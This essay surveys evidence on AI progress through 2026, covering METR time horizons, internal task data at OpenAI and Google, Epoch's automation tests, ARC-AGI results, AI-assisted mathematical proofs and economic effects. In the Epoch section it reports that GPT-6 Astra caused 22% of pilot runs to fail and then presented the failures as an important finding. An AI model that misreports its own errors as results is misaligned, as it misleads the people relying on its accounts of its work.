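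The same increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

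The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 probably came from the scale. The scale can't explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 both lie above the easy stretch. Opus 4.6 came less than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its horizon was twelve times as long. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's range, 5.3 hours, the doubling time was under five months.

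The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included their uncertainty in the analysis. If the people METR hired were slower or faster than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their ratios.

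METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, and AI progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

So the trend is better supported than any single time-horizon estimate. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that GPT-6 Astra does a week's work, but would find it much harder to dispute that models finish far longer tasks of this kind than they did two years ago.

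### Clean tasks, messy work and judgement

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and usually a program to mark the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. The people METR times are also new to the task, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an established employee could.

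METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the first results, warned that models couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. It also called the link between the rising horizon and real-world impact unclear.

Models do much worse when their work is marked more strictly. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignored conventions. If that rate held for tasks of every length, a model that passed the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time. It would have no 80% horizon, because its success rate could not exceed about 50% even on the shortest tasks.

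In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to include tasks that no program can mark. On these tasks, models produced no useful evaluation design and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure matters for forecasts that AI will soon take over that research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the result didn't surprise him. But METR also reported a large improvement in the same update. It rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

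Those two findings are hard to reconcile, and Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work of this kind. Perhaps a design can be competent without being worth the time to run. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A rating of "borderline" can't be plotted on a scale of hours, and another reviewer might rate the same work differently.

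### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do on tasks that employees give them at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues from these data that charts like METR's badly mislead readers about current AI and how fast it will improve. He doesn't deny that the real capabilities are impressive. He thinks that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks, and that forecasters relied on them because they had nothing better.

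Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR horizons at 80% success. For matching models, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

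Twelve minutes seems short next to OpenAI's own headline figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

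The 12 minutes and the 46% can both be right, because they can be two points on the same curve. A curve of METR's kind that passes through both has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Its k is about 0.58, well below the 0.81 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, so success at OpenAI evidently depends less on task length, and agents fail many short tasks. The 50% horizon on METR's tasks is a working week, nearly 20 times the two hours at OpenAI. That gap is still large, but it is smaller than the gap at 80% success, the level Naam uses for his comparison.

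Part of the gap arises because the two sets of durations are based on different people. METR times newcomers and accepts that its durations probably overestimate how long an expert would take, whereas The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says OpenAI's tasks take researchers two to four hours. A researcher who knows the code may need ten minutes for a repair that would take a newcomer an hour. Correcting for this would shrink the 33-fold gap but seems unlikely to close it.

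Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure to convert from. His result still looks about right. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is between six and seven hours, and if GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data from Anthropic, so he can't rule this out. It could greatly affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare two companies' internal results with the best model from anyone. It has much less effect on the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

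The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging. Employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea was never going to work. METR removes faulty tasks, but a record of real requests includes them. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would make the 80% horizon five and a half times shorter, while the 50% horizon would fall by only about a third. If 20% were impossible, no agent could exceed 80%.

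Someone would have to review the failed tasks to determine how many were impossible. Until then, Naam's figures are good evidence that companies can't leave their agents unsupervised, but weaker evidence of how much the agents could do with clear, feasible instructions. Managers have to deal with the requests people actually make, so the less favourable figure is the relevant one for deciding whom to replace.

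### One organisation's everyday tasks

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of whether AI models could do the work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

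Epoch would have rejected any of these results or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% did not mean that the model saved 65% of the work, because someone still has to find the mistakes before fixing them. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's graphics.

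Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it was sensible, but the average now covers only tasks models still fail. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the score could stay near 65% for years even if the staff's work changed completely.

A reader of that article pointed to a worse result from paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, the best agent completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Almost half of the failures were finished work of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete or unusable files. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But GPT-5 did this badly at freelance work in the same year that METR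 estimated its time horizon at two to four hours.

### A low level that is rising quickly

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon in real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on METR's tasks, agents in companies would stay about 18 months behind the chart, but the tasks they could do would still become ten times as long each year. A short horizon in real work therefore doesn't by itself show slow progress.

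Naam also claims that progress is slow, which needs separate evidence. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If he is right, the delay is getting longer.

OpenAI's results on two-to-four-hour tasks suggest the opposite. Scores rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. On GPT-5's curve, that rise corresponds to a horizon 3.6 times as long, or a doubling every 3.8 months, which is almost exactly METR's rate. The flatter curve that fits OpenAI's own data would imply faster doubling.

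The conflict may come from the choice of an 80% success threshold. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder and vaguer work. If the share of impossible requests rose from 10% to 15%, the 80% horizon would fall by more than half on GPT-5's curve, enough to cancel a doubling in ability. The horizon at around 50% success is less sensitive to this, so it seems the better guide to the trend. But it is one company's estimate for two months of one year, and researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

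Scores on the Epoch test also changed quickly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round, which all six models failed. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no better than its predecessor in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from Fable 5.1's 65% only weeks earlier. Anyone who followed only one of the two companies would have misjudged the pace of progress.

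All of these tests measure whether a model can finish a job alone, but most people work alongside it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times from four months of model development. The pilot measures only how much better one model is than another, whereas METR's developer trial compared working with AI to working without it.

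It was a single task, and it was unusually easy to mark because anyone can time a program. The gain would also be smaller across an ordinary job. If work of this kind took up half of a researcher's week, doing it 1.8 times as fast would make the week's work as a whole only about 1.3 times as fast.

The boldest claim about real work comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's staff saw a good deal of confidential material for the assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine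 it.

The doubling is therefore an informed opinion that outsiders can't check. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its rate of progress soon. He wants Anthropic to publish the kind of task data that OpenAI has published, which would also show whether Anthropic's agents are as far ahead of other agents in daily work as some of his critics think.

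## Whether AI systems can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

A model that can do a week's programming may still be relying on the millions of programs in its training data. Some sceptics accept that AI has become more skilled but deny that it has become more intelligent. They therefore care most about unfamiliar problems, where recall helps least. Until mid-2024 the evidence supported these sceptics, because language models failed almost completely at grid puzzles that most people find fairly easy. Models have since come close to perfect scores on harder tests of the same kind, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. The claim that the systems only repeat what they have seen is no longer plausible. The sceptics' better arguments are now about how much data and computing power the systems need.

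### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet published the ARC-AGI-1 test with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The test consists of puzzles made of small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle has a few worked examples, which pair an input grid with an output grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input.

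In a made-up puzzle of this kind, the first input has three blue shapes on a black background, made of two, three and five squares. In the output, the five-square shape has turned red. That shape is also furthest to the left, so the rule could be about size or position. In the second example, the largest shape is on the right and again turns red, which rules out position. The test input has four blue shapes. The solver must draw the whole grid with the largest shape in red, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong.

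Solving the puzzles takes no knowledge beyond basics such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the previous rule helps little. Guessing does not work either, because there are 10^100 ways to fill a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours.

### Four years near zero

GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimates, yet its successor GPT-4o solved only 5% in mid-2024. Over the same period, the best MMLU score roughly doubled. A general improvement in reasoning should have raised scores on both tests. Instead, the models improved mainly on questions that resembled their training data, as the skill claim predicts.

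This was the sceptics' best evidence, but two results already complicated it. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations and used no language model, so some of the puzzles evidently required less intelligence than they seemed to. Then in June 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt got GPT-4o, the same model that scored 5%, to about 43% by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. Its low score had been partly due to having to answer at once, although a sceptic could attribute the improvement to the search rather than the model.

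### What o3 changed

In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs contests on Chollet's tests, first estimated that the lower score cost about $20 a puzzle, then raised its estimate to about $200. At that rate the higher score cost more than $30,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The version OpenAI released the following April was cheaper to run and scored about 53%.

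The price of o3 was a good reason to doubt its usefulness, but not its ability to adapt. ARC Prize (2025) came to regard reasoning systems as comparable in importance to the invention of large language models, while maintaining that AGI still needed new ideas. The sceptics were right that scaling up pre-training had achieved almost nothing on these puzzles, but wrong if they inferred that language models would never solve them.

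ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average person who tried them got about 60% right. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the best reached 24%. ARC Prize puts that team's cost at $0.20 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so none of these teams could use the largest commercial models.

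Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes one of the leading entries. Several agents, all running on a compressed open-weight model, separately write programs that turn inputs into outputs and test them on the worked examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics chips for twelve hours. Chollet and colleagues call the general method a "refinement loop", and it resembles what Greenblatt did by hand with GPT-4o.

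High scores on a familiar puzzle format prove less than they would have in 2019. Developers can generate any number of similar puzzles for training, and ARC Prize has found models using the right colour for each number in a grid without being told which colours the numbers stood for, which suggests that they had seen such puzzles before. Low scores can also be achieved at very little cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. That score would have been close to third place in the 2025 contest, although the contest used different puzzles. Neither point is nearly enough to explain a score of 91%, but both are reasons to prefer a test with a new format as well as new answers.

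### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether AI systems can solve problems unlike those they were trained on. It consists of hundreds of small turn-based games made by human designers, and the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. According to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored 0.26%. ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring hidden so that nobody can train a model on their solutions.

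Progress was slow at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 7.8% in July. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. If the skill claim is right, we would expect almost exactly this kind of system, one that can prove such a theorem but can't work out a simple video game.

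OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to the test setup. It reports that Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress its history when that grew long. With both settings on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Later models showed the same gap between runs with and without these settings, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

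| Model | Result reported | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. This setup is fairer for comparing companies because it treats all their models alike. The last column is more relevant to whether a machine can master an unfamiliar game, since a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a move ago.

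The comparison with people is the result most relevant to Chollet's definition, because each action in a game counts as experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. In the standard setup, the whole test cost less at Astra's highest reasoning level (about $26,000) than at the medium level ($48,000), where it made many more moves.

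Scores rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about four months, and it isn't clear how much of the rise came from greater ability. The test games are hidden, so models can't have memorised the solutions, but a company could have built hundreds of similar games and trained its model on those. Frieder's contest entry is some evidence against this explanation. It scored 75.56% with an open-weight model that learned each test game only by trying things out and keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

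Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has conceded a good deal. Faisal reports that its team now thinks the best AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, using the same planning, memory and exploration as in the games. The team plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at an "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The complaint that it is moving the goalposts is only slightly justified, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a perfect score on one family of games would not show that a system has that ability.

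The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a different objection in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do. Her research group tested this in 2025 on simpler grid puzzles by asking models to state the rule as well as draw the answer. The best models drew the right grid about as often as people, but their rules relied more often than people's on accidental features of the examples. A model can therefore answer correctly using a rule that would fail on the next puzzle, although a system that did this often would struggle to finish whole games.

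### A test set in October 2025

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of novelty because nobody knows the answers. In October 2025 the sceptic who used ChatGPT mainly for search argued about this online with a more optimistic reader. The reader predicted that within two years AI would read every mathematics paper and combine parts of old results into new ones, and said it didn't matter how a machine reached a proof as long as the proof was valid. The sceptic replied that mathematicians were then using language models to find papers and combining the results themselves, but said that if a model could read the literature and come up with new proofs when told to, that would count as a novel idea.

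This was a fair test, stated in advance. The next month the same sceptic wrote that language models had produced trillions of words without a single correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Some optimists had a milder form of this doubt. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. But by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

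### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time, which would mean the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until its speed grows without limit, while its total energy stays finite. The official wording allows an outside force in a proof of breakdown, so this settles the problem, though it leaves open the case with no outside force.

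About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write it out and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but they don't have to check the reasoning.

OpenAI's staff did more than tell the agents to solve the problem. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one and gave them that solution as a starting point. They also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

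The central idea also came from humans. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had shown how to build a breakdown from an infinite cascade of well-behaved layers. But combining the layers made the outside force irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents got round that obstacle. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been pursuing the same approach with Alpöge and language models for about a year. Rumours of their progress prompted OpenAI to start. OpenAI denies that anyone there saw their work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models.

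### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many prime numbers are below any given number. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the formula is off by about 3,100. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error always stays small, in this case below about 92,000. Formally, the hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation involving the zeta function, called zeros, all lie on a single line.

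Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis that summer. Claude failed, but along the way it proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than anyone had shown before. TechSpot reports that staff mostly offered encouragement, such as telling the model to keep going. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Anthropic says that Claude and another employee translated it into Lean. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

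The full proof came on 20 November, and Alpöge did much more to guide it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) puts it at more than 250,000 pages, so confidence in it has to rest on the software. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including those by two independent verifiers. The next day two organisations responsible for Lean and its library endorsed the proof, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed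 in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement of "full confidence" in it. Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

AI has therefore passed the test of October 2025. The summer's result about the zeros is by far the least famous case but the clearest, because people supplied almost nothing except the question. Denying that a language model has ever produced a novel idea now requires a definition of "novel idea" that excludes what Maynard described. The two Millennium problems are stronger evidence of what people and AI can do together than of what AI can do alone.

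### A field with a perfect marker

Marcus's objection to the Riemann proof, that other fields have nothing like Lean, applies to every theorem above. Sceptics can accept all of these theorems and still doubt that the methods will work outside mathematics.

Part of the reply is that Lean can check a proof but can't show an agent which approach to try. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide even less help, since the player has to work out what counts as winning. So AI can cope with sparse feedback, but these games do eventually register a win, while much real work never gives a clear signal of success.

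Mathematics also provides evidence for the sceptics, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct but not whether anyone can learn from it. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised that one of the papers they released could only be described as AI slop. The models did very well at writing proofs that software could check, but they explained them badly, and they also did badly on METR's tasks of judgement. The objection is still a reason not to assume equal progress elsewhere, though it doesn't make the proofs less original.

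### Search and insight

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. It would take more than 5,000 people, each writing 1,000 words a day for fifty years, to match that. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The scale of the effort does not by itself show that the agents found the solution by trying every possibility.

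The agents can't have tried every possible route to a proof. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^100 routes. Even if the agents had tried a complete route with every token they wrote, they would have covered only about one in 10^89 of them. They must have been very good at judging which routes were promising, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight. Mathematicians also make many failed attempts, which they rarely publish.

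But the sceptics are right about efficiency. Martínez-Zoroa developed the layered approach without 10,000 assistants, in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, when almost everyone else in the field was using computer simulations. Choosing an unfashionable approach that nobody has shown to work is close to what ARC Prize means by invention. Maynard's comment suggests that AI can sometimes do something similar, but one expert's opinion of one result doesn't show how often.

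### How much data a system needs

Language models are trained on far more language than any person encounters. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 100,000 times as much language. The October sceptic made a similar comparison for AlphaStar, estimating that it played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II against itself. That is more than 2,500 times as much practice as professional players needed, even on very generous assumptions about how much they play.

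One reply is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has equipped them to see objects and learn language. Another is that a company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it likes. Both are reasonable, but neither closes a gap this large, and people who make the second reply accept that models learn less efficiently and argue that this doesn't matter.

Some researchers are trying to reduce the gap directly. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. It matched the best 2024 results with GPT-4o on the original test but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a different network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. These results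 show real progress on learning from little data, but the small systems are still far behind those trained on most of the internet.

Progress looks larger if one counts only what a system needs after its training. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned Atari video games by practising each one for the equivalent of about 38 days. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar ARC games in fewer moves than a typical person. Atari games are faster and harder to see clearly than ARC's, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the change is large even after any reasonable allowance for that. The October sceptic had also suggested that, judged by generalisation, AI might have made only a little progress in ten years. That is now clearly wrong about learning during use, though the sceptic's complaint still holds for the training that comes first.

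This matters most for work that leaves few records. Hardly any transcripts of psychotherapy exist for a model to learn from, and negotiators seldom publish what they said in private. A new employee learns such work over months by watching and making mistakes. Frieder's agents learn a game by keeping notes, without any change to the model, but nobody has yet shown that notes are enough to learn a profession.

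## Use, revenue and productivity

By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI every week, and customers were paying about $100 billion a year for it. Yet most studies found little effect on pay, hours or profits outside the technology industry. Sceptics treat these findings as the measure of progress that matters. They are good evidence of how much AI has changed the economy, but weaker evidence of how capable AI is, because every measure of deployment also depends on things other than capability.

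| Measure | Can rise without better AI when | Can stay flat despite better AI when |
|---|---|---|
| Users | companies give the product away | nearly everyone already uses it |
| Revenue | firms buy tools because rivals do | prices fall |
| Share of work time | employers insist that staff use AI | the tools finish the work sooner |
| Output per worker | firms buy more machinery | the gains are in a small part of the economy |
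| Job losses | firms reverse earlier over-hiring | cheaper work attracts more customers |
| Profits | competition weakens | competition passes the savings to customers |

### Users and revenue

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025.

AI products also had many users in 2015. In June of that year, Apple said Siri was handling a billion requests a week, and by 2016 Google Translate had more than 500 million users. User numbers alone would make the assistants of 2015 look far more capable than they were.

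Revenue is better evidence, because customers can stop paying. OpenAI had no product when it was founded in December 2015. By July 2026, it and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion. Use must have grown even faster than revenue, because prices for a given level of performance were falling steeply.

Revenue reflects what buyers expect to gain, and buyers who are still experimenting may be wrong. They may also be paying less than the full cost. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that companies making AI models and applications are the least profitable part of the industry's supply chain (Fortune, 2026). $100 billion is also less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, so even if customers were delighted, national statistics would barely change.

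### How much work involves AI

About 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI, and about 10% said so two years later. The Bureau had been asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, but it then began asking whether they used it in any business function. By the end of 2025 roughly 18% said yes, but some of that increase came from the new wording.

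Larger firms generally use AI more, though Federal Reserve (2026) research found that the smallest firms use it more than their size would suggest. Use is especially high in finance and professional services. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), with most of its analysis done in June 2026, concluded that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives that August, also describes adoption as widespread but shallow.

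Hours of use are more informative than counts of firms, which give a two-person shop that drafts letters with ChatGPT the same weight as a bank. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from surveys that Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% the previous November. They put the time saved at 1.6% of all working hours, based on users' own reports.

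If users were right about the time they saved, and used all of it productively, national output per hour would have risen by about 1.6% in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, or about 0.6% a year. A gain of that size is hard to see in statistics that commonly move by more for other reasons. The users' own accounts therefore suggest that national gains would be small.

### "Zero financial payoff"

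Slok wrote in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Lichtenberg (2026) sets out Slok's evidence in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker is rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Profit margins show the same split. Slok also cites the San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and equipment can't explain, and sees no lift from AI there either. He adds that mainstream companies have started to treat spending on AI as a cost to cut.

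Margins are the weaker half of this case. If two supermarkets each use AI to cut their costs by 1%, competition may force both to cut prices, and shoppers get the benefit. Margins also move for many other reasons. Slok (2026) notes in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that health care margins have halved since 2015, a fall that began long before chatbots were available to hospitals.

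Revenue per worker is harder to dismiss, because it should have risen if AI had made ordinary large companies much more productive. But a few of the 493 companies could have made large gains without raising the average much. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, thinks that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained significantly. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes him as saying that most firms have not yet used it on any scale, while others have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it. If a tenth of firms became 10% more productive and the rest did not change, the average would rise by just 1%.

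Slok's explanation has varied. In July he warned that the gains were taking longer than expected, according to Fortune (2026). By October he questioned whether ordinary companies could turn cheap intelligence into profit at all, because in business "intelligence is mostly judgment". Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, still expects the investment to raise productivity and profits.

### Pay, hours and jobs

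The most careful study of workers, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed 25,000 people in Denmark in 11 occupations that AI is especially likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. It matched their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024 and compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

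They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect above 2%. The result was the same for daily users, for people who reported large gains, and at workplaces that provided chatbots and training. This is evidence against the view that better management is all that's missing. In workplaces that encouraged use and offered both tools and training, 28% of workers used chatbots daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day, but their pay didn't change.

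Work did change in other ways. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. Adopters were also more likely to move to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

The study is compatible with larger productivity gains than headlines about it suggest. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimated average time savings of 3%. If employers had passed half of that on in pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, an increase the later version can't rule out. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so time savings needn't reduce hours worked. The researchers couldn't measure output because their financial data on firms stopped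 in 2022. Their records also end before programming agents came into wide use.

Evidence on jobs is mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that pay had risen in the American occupations most exposed to language models, with little effect on unemployment. It also cites payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while it rose among older workers in those jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted chatbots, which suggests another cause.

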